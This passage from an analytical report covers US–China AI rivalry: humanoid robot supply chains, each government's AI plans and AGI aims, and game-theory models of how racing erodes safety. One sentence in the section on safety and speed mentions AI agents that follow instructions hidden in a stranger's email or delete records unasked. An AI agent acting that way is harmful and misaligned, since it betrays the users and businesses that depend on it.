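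Price is another obstacle. The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says Chinese humanoids are cheaper than foreign ones but still "far too expensive for widespread deployment". A factory that only needs to repeat one movement can usually buy an ordinary robot arm instead.

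### The parts of a robot

Each joint of a robot needs a motor and usually a reducer, a set of gears that lowers speed and increases turning force. If a motor spins 3,000 times a minute, a reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns the joint 30 times a minute with almost 100 times the motor's turning force.

Good reducers are hard to make because small errors at a joint become larger at the hand. If the gears in a shoulder have a tenth of a degree of play, a hand one metre away can be off by 1.7 millimetres. An error of that size can ruin the assembly of a phone, though it may not matter when a robot waves to visitors.

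No country leads in every part:

| Layer | What it does | Major companies |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the joints | Yaskawa (Japan), Siemens (Germany), Inovance (China) |
| Reducers | Turn speed into force | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) |
| Sensors | Detect objects, distance and touch | Sony (Japan), Sick (Germany), Hesai and RoboSense (China) |
| Batteries | Power robots that move around | CATL and BYD (China), LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI (South Korea) |
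| Chips | Run the software and control the motors | Nvidia and Qualcomm (United States), Infineon (Germany) |
| Control models | Decide how to move | Google, Physical Intelligence and Figure AI (United States), AgiBot and Galbot (China) |

Foreign ownership makes it harder to assign some robot makers to one country. Kuka, Germany's best-known maker of robot arms, belongs to the Chinese appliance company Midea, and South Korea's Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, an American pioneer of walking robots.

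Chinese companies are trying to make more of their robots' parts themselves. Unitree develops its own motors, reducers, controllers and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. An AgiBot spin-off has made more than 15,000 robot hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). The American bank Morgan Stanley estimates that local parts help make Chinese robots at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones on average. Companies with nearby suppliers can also test new joints sooner than companies that order them from another continent.

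China is probably weakest in chips. A robot's processor has to fit inside the machine and run on a battery, so a less efficient chip is a bigger handicap in a robot than in a data centre with plenty of electricity.

### The software that controls movement

A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. This works well if every car door arrives in exactly the same position, but not if the robot has to pick a crumpled shirt out of a basket.

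Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into arm and hand movements. The robot moves a little, looks again and adjusts. But VLAs are weak at physical reasoning. A model may recognize a cup without having learned that a full one will spill if it tips.

Developers have therefore begun to combine VLAs with world models, which predict what will happen next. A robot can then predict the result of a movement as well as choose one. Counterpoint Research says this combination makes robots more reliable in changing surroundings and lets them handle new tasks after few or no examples, but the firm gives no test results.

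Training data is a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but no similar collection records the forces and joint angles needed to fold a shirt. Companies have to produce much of this data themselves, often by having people guide robots through tasks. Eric Guo, who runs the Chinese company AI² Robotics, told Chan that collecting enough data from varied settings could take years.

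Chan reports that, by some measures, the United States is ahead in these robot "brains", while China is ahead in mass production, hardware and data collection. The American lead is plausible, because American companies have the best language models and far more computing power. But a good language model can't necessarily control a robot's hand, and none of the tests behind the estimated lag of four to eight months involved a robot. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Chinese company Robotera, claims that China leads in the algorithms too, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

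### Government support and Unitree's listing

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) puts robotics at the centre of the country's industrial system and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR (2026). The plan also calls for ways to fund new industries, including embodied AI, and share their risks. Embodied AI is the Chinese government's usual term for AI that works through a physical body. In 2026 the government published national standards for humanoids, which could make it easier to use one company's parts in another company's robot.

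Chinese buyers ordered more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) worth of humanoid robots in 2025, and Morgan Stanley found that many of the orders came from state-owned companies. These orders keep factories busy and help engineers learn, but they are weak evidence that humanoids save money, because state-owned companies may buy them to support national policy. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and its government warned of a bubble.

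American policy is less developed. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether robot imports threaten national security, a process that can lead to tariffs. In June 2026, The Robot Report described a national strategy that A3 had presented to lawmakers. It would create a federal robotics office, offer tax incentives, pay for more training and require the government to buy American robots. A3 represents companies that would benefit from these measures. Tariffs could work against the strategy's main aim by making imported robots more expensive for American factories that want to automate.

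Unitree's share sale was the clearest sign of investors' enthusiasm for humanoids. On 19 August 2026 the company became the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the issue price, before falling back. Unlike many robotics start-ups, Unitree is profitable. It earned 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

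Unitree sells mostly to researchers, teachers, software developers and entertainers, who often buy in small batches. Its profits show that a company can make money building humanoids, but not that humanoids can profitably replace factory workers. Unitree's share price only makes sense if the company finds a much larger market.

### Will factories or software decide who wins?

People who expect manufacturing scale to decide the contest argue that a company making 10,000 robots a year can spread the cost of its tools and designs over more machines than one making 300, and finds out sooner which parts fail. Morgan Stanley compares Chinese humanoids today with the country's electric cars ten years ago, and expects the humanoids to become a major export. China already exports robots to 148 countries and regions, with sales worth 11.32 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to customs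 data published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

Having more robots at work could also improve the software, because the robots can record more data for training better control models. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises research by the American think tank RAND, which found that Chinese AI developers are more concentrated in robotics, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles than American ones. Companies in these fields may find it easier to get data from factories and roads, though RAND only counted companies and did not measure the quality of their products.

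This advantage is smaller than the shipment figures suggest, because a robot that performs the same dance every evening produces little data about assembling a gearbox. Robots in data-collection centres and pharmacies are probably more useful to developers, but there are fewer of them.

The argument for software is that humanoids can already sprint, box and turn somersaults, so their motors and joints are good enough for many jobs, but most can't handle an untidy room without help. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said at a Beijing conference in August 2026 that explosive growth would come once the industry made critical breakthroughs in software. His opinion deserves extra weight because his company is best known for its hardware.

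Suppose an American company developed a model in 2028 that could control a robot well enough to do a warehouse employee's work, and kept the model secret. A Chinese company could sell a robot body for $15,000, but customers might prefer to pay $60,000 for an American robot that could do the work. The American company could also buy Chinese bodies and keep most of the profit, unless either government stopped the trade.

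An American lead in robot software would have to last long enough for American companies to build factories and find suppliers. Chinese developers have usually matched American language models within months, while building up a supply of motors, reducers and hands can take years. If control software spreads as quickly as language models have, China would have the better chance of supplying most of the world's humanoids. The American lead could last longer if robot data turns out to be much harder to copy than text.

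Software will probably determine when humanoids become useful, and China is better placed to build them cheaply once they are. Repeat orders from private factories would be better evidence of progress than another jump in shipments, because a company that buys 200 more humanoids after using 20 for a year has presumably found them worth the cost.

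## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

The American and Chinese governments both want to lead the world in AI, spread it through their economies and use it in their armed forces. There is much less evidence that both are trying to build AGI first. Some American companies expect to build it soon, and at least one leading Chinese company wants to, but Beijing's published plans devote far more space to using AI than to developing AGI.

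### What the American government wants

The White House set out American aims most fully in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it with the space race. The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem, from chips to models to applications, to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Unlike the space race, which had a recognisable finish in the Moon landing, this race has no clear end because a country can always enlarge its ecosystem. The introduction doesn't mention AGI.

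The plan calls for the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead in applying them. It identifies the main bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large organisations and sectors such as health care. One of its remedies is to set up centres where companies can try out AI tools quickly and share the results. The White House also wants allies to build on American technology, and it sees strategic value in open-weight models because they could become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide.

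When Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the two countries would cooperate on shared risks but should have "no illusions" about their differences. Bessent used "superintelligence" in the administration's broad sense, so his speech isn't evidence of a government project to build something far beyond human ability.

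### What the Chinese government wants

China's 2017 plan also treated AI as a contest. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council aims to build a "first-mover advantage" and notes that other developed countries were trying to seize the initiative. It also admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips.

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) set out how to implement "AI Plus", an initiative that the government's annual work report had mentioned in 2024. It is meant to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The newer targets are about using AI, while the 2017 targets are mostly about catching up and then leading.

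| Target year | 2017 plan | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world; core industry above 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Smart devices and AI agents reach more than 70% adoption |
| 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Smart devices and AI agents reach more than 90% adoption |
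| 2035 | | China fully enters an "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The adoption targets are less demanding than they look. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones and computers, so China could make a lot of progress towards 90% as people replace their old phones. AI Plus also supports research into new kinds of models and very large computing clusters, so it isn't only a plan to use existing technology.

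The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, gives AI a much larger role than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30, presumably by different rules. It finds that the new plan concentrates on productive uses of AI, whereas the earlier plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier.

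China still wants to lead. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced fields. In it, the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier, Chinese science officials still saw themselves as catching up with the United States.

Chorzempa finds the American and Chinese plans strikingly similar. Both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition, try to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the safety risks. They differ most over the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove rules that it thinks hold companies back, while Beijing wants the state to help build chips, computing networks and a national data market that don't depend on the United States.

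### Does Beijing want AGI?

The five-year plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although China's top leaders had briefly used the term at a Politburo meeting in 2023.

The phrase is cautious, because a government can explore a pathway without promising to reach the end of it. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might describe software that is useful for many tasks but falls well short of AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited DigiChina's forum, notes that the government's 2026 work report didn't mention AGI. She infers that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal and wants to explore the economic value of other kinds of AI in the meantime.

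*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, makes the opposing case that Beijing is combining AGI and adoption in one state-directed project rather than choosing between them. It traces Beijing's interest in AGI to a reference to "general artificial intelligence" in the 2017 plan, but this argument is weak because it depends on the same ambiguous term. The idea that the two aims can support each other is more convincing, since chips, data and engineers are useful for both.

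There is clearer evidence that companies are interested in AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create it, though this doesn't prove that the government wants the same. Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, argues that Beijing generally makes its preferred choices cheaper rather than ordering companies to build particular models. For example, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. DeepSeek can therefore follow government priorities in some of its work and still pursue AGI.

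The chip shortage makes Beijing's intentions harder to judge, because a country so short of compute would have good reason to emphasise adoption even if its leaders badly wanted AGI. Beijing's restrictions on some purchases of H200 chips are better evidence of those intentions. Leaders who believed that the first country to reach AGI would win everything would probably have let companies buy as many as they could. But China's leaders may have wanted AGI and decided that relying on an American supplier was too risky.

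Beijing seems to be keeping AGI open as an option without organising its policy around building it first. There could be a secret programme that public plans wouldn't reveal.

The race to AGI is more visible among American companies. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that something equivalent to AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months, and in February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a near-term thing". Costigan argues that such statements drive the American debate, while in China the government has steered attention towards existing AI.

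### Can talk of a race create one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, warned that describing AI development as a race could help cause one. The paper discussed the dangers of the language itself, of the race it might start, and of someone winning that race.

Suppose Chinese leaders want AI mainly for factories and hospitals, but American officials announce that China is racing to build superintelligence. The Americans then fund a larger programme of their own and block more chip sales to China. Chinese leaders now face a rival that seems to expect a decisive advantage, so they start a superintelligence programme too, and the false American claim becomes true.

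Each government's documents contain some of this reasoning. The State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by pointing to other countries' strategies. Eight years later, Trump introduced the American plan by warning that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". Both governments use foreign competition to justify their own efforts, but either might have done almost as much without it, because the economic growth AI promises is reason enough to invest.

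Describing AI development as a race can also make caution look like a concession to the other side. If all that matters is finishing first, a rule that requires three months of testing looks like a three-month delay that helps the rival. Trump's explanation for avoiding guardrails follows this logic. He might have opposed them anyway, because his administration also objects to AI regulation for reasons unrelated to China, such as the claim that it favours established companies.

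*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is thin and that American belief in one could become self-fulfilling. The five-year plan, published later, does mention AGI, but its cautious wording fits this account better than it fits a race to superintelligence. American AI companies stand to gain from the belief that China is racing, because a government that fears losing is more likely to approve data centres quickly and less likely to slow companies down with regulation.

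*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, argued that military spending on AI didn't fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rival states react to each other by building up their forces unusually fast. AI accounted for only a small part of military budgets. If a country spent $800 billion a year on its armed forces, including $8 billion on AI, doubling its AI spending would raise its military budget by only 1%. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Private companies do most of the work on it, and buying chips to develop commercial products such as office software is not a military buildup.

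Scharre worried that armed forces might deploy unreliable AI systems because they feared falling behind, and this could happen without any surge in spending.

### Why the rivalry may be real anyway

Both governments have military plans for AI. The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and regularly compare their progress with rivals'. China's 2017 plan lists national defence as an aim and calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results. Janes, a defence information company, reports that China's new five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and autonomous systems.

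These plans also weaken Scharre's distinction between commercial and military AI. The White House recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to cloud companies' computing power in a national emergency. A data centre that runs commercial AI in peacetime could then run military software in a war. Military budgets would include only part of that computing power, so they could leave out much of what worries a rival.

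Governments also have reason to compete because the first mover may gain an advantage. If one country's models became much better at finding flaws in software, its intelligence agencies could use those flaws to break into foreign networks before the other side fixed them. An early lead in AI could also grow if the leader used its models to speed up research on the next generation. Chinese leaders would have to take both possibilities seriously even if they had no interest in AGI. American officials can't assume that Beijing's priorities will stay the same, because a country that builds computing clusters for its factories can later use them to train a frontier model.

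These are good reasons for each country to watch the other closely, but they don't establish that a single breakthrough will decide the contest. China's best models have usually followed American ones within months, so a lead would be permanent only if it grew much faster than it has so far or very quickly produced a decisive military result.

### Does the first country to invent a technology win?

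In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers gain more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. This challenges the common view that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries. Spreading a technology this way takes decades, because companies have to reorganise their work and schools have to train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

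Ding's cases include the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Germany was ahead in much of the most advanced science and dominated the new synthetic dye industry, so it should have had the better chance of taking Britain's place if leadership in new industries decided the outcome. Ding explains the American rise partly by the spread of machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts for products as different as sewing machines and bicycles. The United States also trained many mechanical engineers and adopted common technical standards, so methods that worked in one industry could move to another.

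Adoption can matter more than invention. Suppose a new technology raises productivity by 10% wherever companies use it. If the country that invented it uses it in a fifth of its economy, total output rises by about 2%. If a rival gets the technology a year later but uses it in three-fifths of its economy, the rival's output rises by about 6%.

Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China, even though Beijing talks so much about adoption. He has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. The DigiChina forum offers evidence on both sides. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, reports that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, although American companies started testing years earlier. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China cites an estimate from a Chinese state-backed think tank that cloud computing use is about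 28% in China and 60% in the United States. That matters for AI because companies without access to cloud services may have to buy their own scarce chips. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, adds that many Chinese discoveries come from state universities and institutes with weak links to the companies that could use them.

The history may also be a poor guide to AI. The United States had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, so engineering education and machine tools don't fully explain its rise. AGI could spread much faster than machine tools did. A factory in 1900 needed new equipment and people who knew how to use it, while a company could rent a capable AI worker over the internet and ask it how to reorganise the business. Adoption might then take a few years instead of decades, which would make being first more valuable.

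The two views of the contest have different consequences for safety. If Ding is right, a government can hold back a risky model for three months and lose little, because the benefits of AI build up over decades and depend on how well the country uses it. A government that expects the first AGI to decide the contest will find even a three-month delay hard to accept.

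## Why would a race make developers less careful?

A developer that skips a safety test keeps all the time it saves, while other people share the danger. For this reason, many researchers expect a race to make AI development less safe. They have explored this argument with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models show when a developer would benefit from being careless, though modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. The models can't show how careful real companies are.

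### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

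score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity" and measures how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

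Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions than the leader:

1. To overtake, the follower has to make up the whole lead, so it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its payoff is then about s − Δ.
2. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets (1 − e)s.
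3. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader does best by setting its safety at exactly Δ/e. If it took more care, the follower would overtake. If it took less, it would add risk for nothing, since it is winning anyway. Safety can't exceed 1, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

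| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 94% |

In the first row, the follower gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 if it accepts defeat, and the same if it overtakes, because it would have to cut its safety to 0.05. Both teams would be better off if the leader chose a safety of 0.5 and still won, since the leader would get 0.5 and the follower 0.1. But the follower could then win with a safety of almost 0.3, so the leader can't be that careful without risking being overtaken.

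Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.5. A near-tie is very dangerous because even a small cut in precautions can decide who wins.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the most care when nobody knows who is ahead. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, the risk of disaster is 50%. If they know both teams' capabilities, the average risk is 67%. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

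An uninformed team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, so the expected gain is x × e × s. But the team would have won half of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds x to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of x/2. When e is 1, the gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of s = 0.5.

Once the teams know their capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, because e is 1. Two random capabilities are less than 0.5 apart in three-quarters of races, so knowledge makes the winner less careful in those races and more careful in the rest.

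Each team in the model chooses once and can't react to the other's choice. In a race that lasts for years, a team might slow down if it could see its rival slowing down, so the model's result isn't a general argument for secrecy.

### When competitors can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the most advanced AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping in step with safety knowledge.

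A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow down from 1 to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how these two costs compare with the rate at which racing brings disaster:

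- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** The firms race, and no agreement to pace themselves forever can last.
- **Between the two costs:** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** Pacing is an equilibrium, but all-out racing isn't, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is 0.9, so both firms would prefer that they both slow down. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The leader therefore keeps racing, even though it would lose only about 1.5% by slowing down alone.

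Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps a new model secret before releasing it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing may then last only if the period of secrecy is short. Information about a rival's progress helps pacing here, the opposite of its effect in the basic model, because the firms can respond to what they learn.

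*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that stop development permanently if they stop at all. In the model, developing more advanced technology creates the danger, which ends when development does. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

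If each firm thinks its rival is very likely to be a reckless type that will never stop, the firms always race until disaster. If they trust each other moderately, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for that proof than stop first.

### When careless behaviour spreads

Real developers may copy whoever seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the simulation, some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start by following them and then copy their opponent's last move.

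Unsafe developers work s times as fast but have a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, an unsafe developer's prize is in effect worth s(1 − p), because it arrives sooner but may never arrive. If s is 1.5 and p is 0.6, that comes to 0.6. Two developers of the same type share the prize, which gives these payoffs:

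| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so unsafe behaviour spreads until every developer gets a payoff of 0.3. If they were all safe, each would get 0.5.

At this speed, developers as a group are better off being safe if the risk of disaster is above 33% (1 − 1/s), but safe behaviour spreads without regulation only if the risk is above 78% (1 − 1/(3s)). Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps between those two levels. Above 78% it is unnecessary, and below 33% it can do harm by slowing down developers who gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. In long races, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, so safe strategies usually win, and encouraging some risk-taking can raise welfare.

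The claim that regulation can do harm depends on who is hurt by a disaster. The model's average payoff counts only developers, and in the basic version a disaster hurts only the careless one, though the results also hold if competitors share the damage. But a 30% chance that a company loses its investment is very different from a 30% chance of a disaster that kills bystanders, so the 33% threshold is a poor guide for a government that has to protect the public.

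### How much speed does competition add?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the argument with a model of the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
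|---|---|---|
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common speed rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common speed rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The difference comes from how much safety a laboratory demands in return for another month of delay. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept the delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of waiting for their profits. A competing laboratory demands much more:

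required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, the total is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. The first term, 0.75, is three times the monthly loss from waiting because each laboratory controls only a third of the hazard. The second term, 7.5, is the loss from falling behind, and it is ten times as large.

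If only one laboratory holds back, it helps much less than a rule that applies to all of them. When one of the three almost stops its capability research, its rivals reduce the share of compute they use for theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

These numbers describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that competing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether it is that strong.

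The answer also depends on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest for the prize accounts for less than half of the difference on average. The 69-month result requires laboratories to spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which companies would be very unlikely to accept. A 12-month limit is more realistic but much less safe.

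### Could a pause be in a government's own interest?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that each country would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a country would gain depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, in which both states lose C.

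Roussel and colleagues set C in units of the value of a safe victory, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty about the technology | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
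| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. If one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

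The case for a moratorium is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because states in the model give up very little by pausing. If both states pause, each has the same chance of winning as if both had raced, and the winner still gets superintelligence. A pause in the model therefore resembles careful development more than a ban. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, so a catastrophe would have to be worse to justify it. The model also omits the difficulty of checking whether the other side has secretly continued.

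Roussel and colleagues suggest that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence comes mostly from open letters, opinion polls and summits in 2023 and 2024. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails in September 2026 is evidence against this. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

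Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 model describes a race to use a risky technology in which competitors can learn more by waiting. Even a selfish state therefore has some reason to wait, though waiting risks letting its rival act first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support their finding that restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage.

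### Does safety always cost speed?

In the basic model, every precaution slows a team down. That reasonably describes a three-month delay for testing, but some safety work also makes a product better. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that AI systems need some safety to be effective in the real world.

AI agents are a good example. A bank won't want an agent that follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email or deletes records without being asked. A company that prevents these failures can sell to more customers and use the money to buy chips. Its own engineers can also give a reliable agent longer tasks, which could speed up their research.

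To include this benefit in the basic model, suppose safety work makes up for half the slowdown it causes, so the score becomes c − s/2. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the follower now has to cut its safety by 0.4 to overtake, because each cut adds only half as much speed. The leader can therefore raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.5. If safety work made up for the whole slowdown, both teams could choose complete safety.

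However, competition rewards only some kinds of safety. Customers notice when an AI agent makes mistakes in their accounts. They have much less reason to pay for a filter that stops someone else from planning an attack, and they may dislike it if it sometimes blocks harmless requests. They also can't easily tell whether a company has reduced a small chance of losing control of a future system. The argument that safety sells is therefore much stronger for everyday reliability than for preventing rare disasters.

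Developers may also respond to better safety methods by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But competition leads them to speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%.

### Does the winner take everything?

A larger prize for winning gives competitors more reason to take risks. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms divide a market, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share. With the values chosen for this example, the firms stop advancing their technology before the total chance of disaster exceeds 78%. If they instead split the market equally whatever their technology, they stop at 22%.

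Real AI markets don't seem to be winner-takes-all so far. Chinese companies have followed American ones within months, and customers can switch to another model. If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology through their economies, a country loses even less by coming second. But competitors act on what they expect, so a government that thinks the first superintelligence will give its owner lasting military control will behave as if W were 1, even if the true figure is much lower.

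Competitors could also agree in advance to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such an agreement to the basic model. Companies promise to donate a fraction τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This lowers their effective enmity to:

e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

Here d measures how little the companies value the donations, from 0 (as much as their own profits) to 1 (not at all). If d is 0, pledging half the prize lowers enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, which raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5 when its lead is 0.2. The same pledge raises safety only to 0.4 if d is 0.4, and has no effect if d is 1.

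Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by joining an agreement to share the gains from AI, especially when the race is dangerous. The main difficulty is enforcement, because a company that has just built an extremely powerful AI may be able to ignore its promise to share. Governments would find sharing harder still, because they can donate money but can't easily share a military advantage with a rival.

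### Who suffers in a disaster?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster ruins every team. This gives the teams a reason to be careful, though it may also seem to exaggerate the danger. If a disaster harmed only outsiders, the winner would get 1 whatever its level of safety, and nothing in the model would stop the teams from dropping all precautions.

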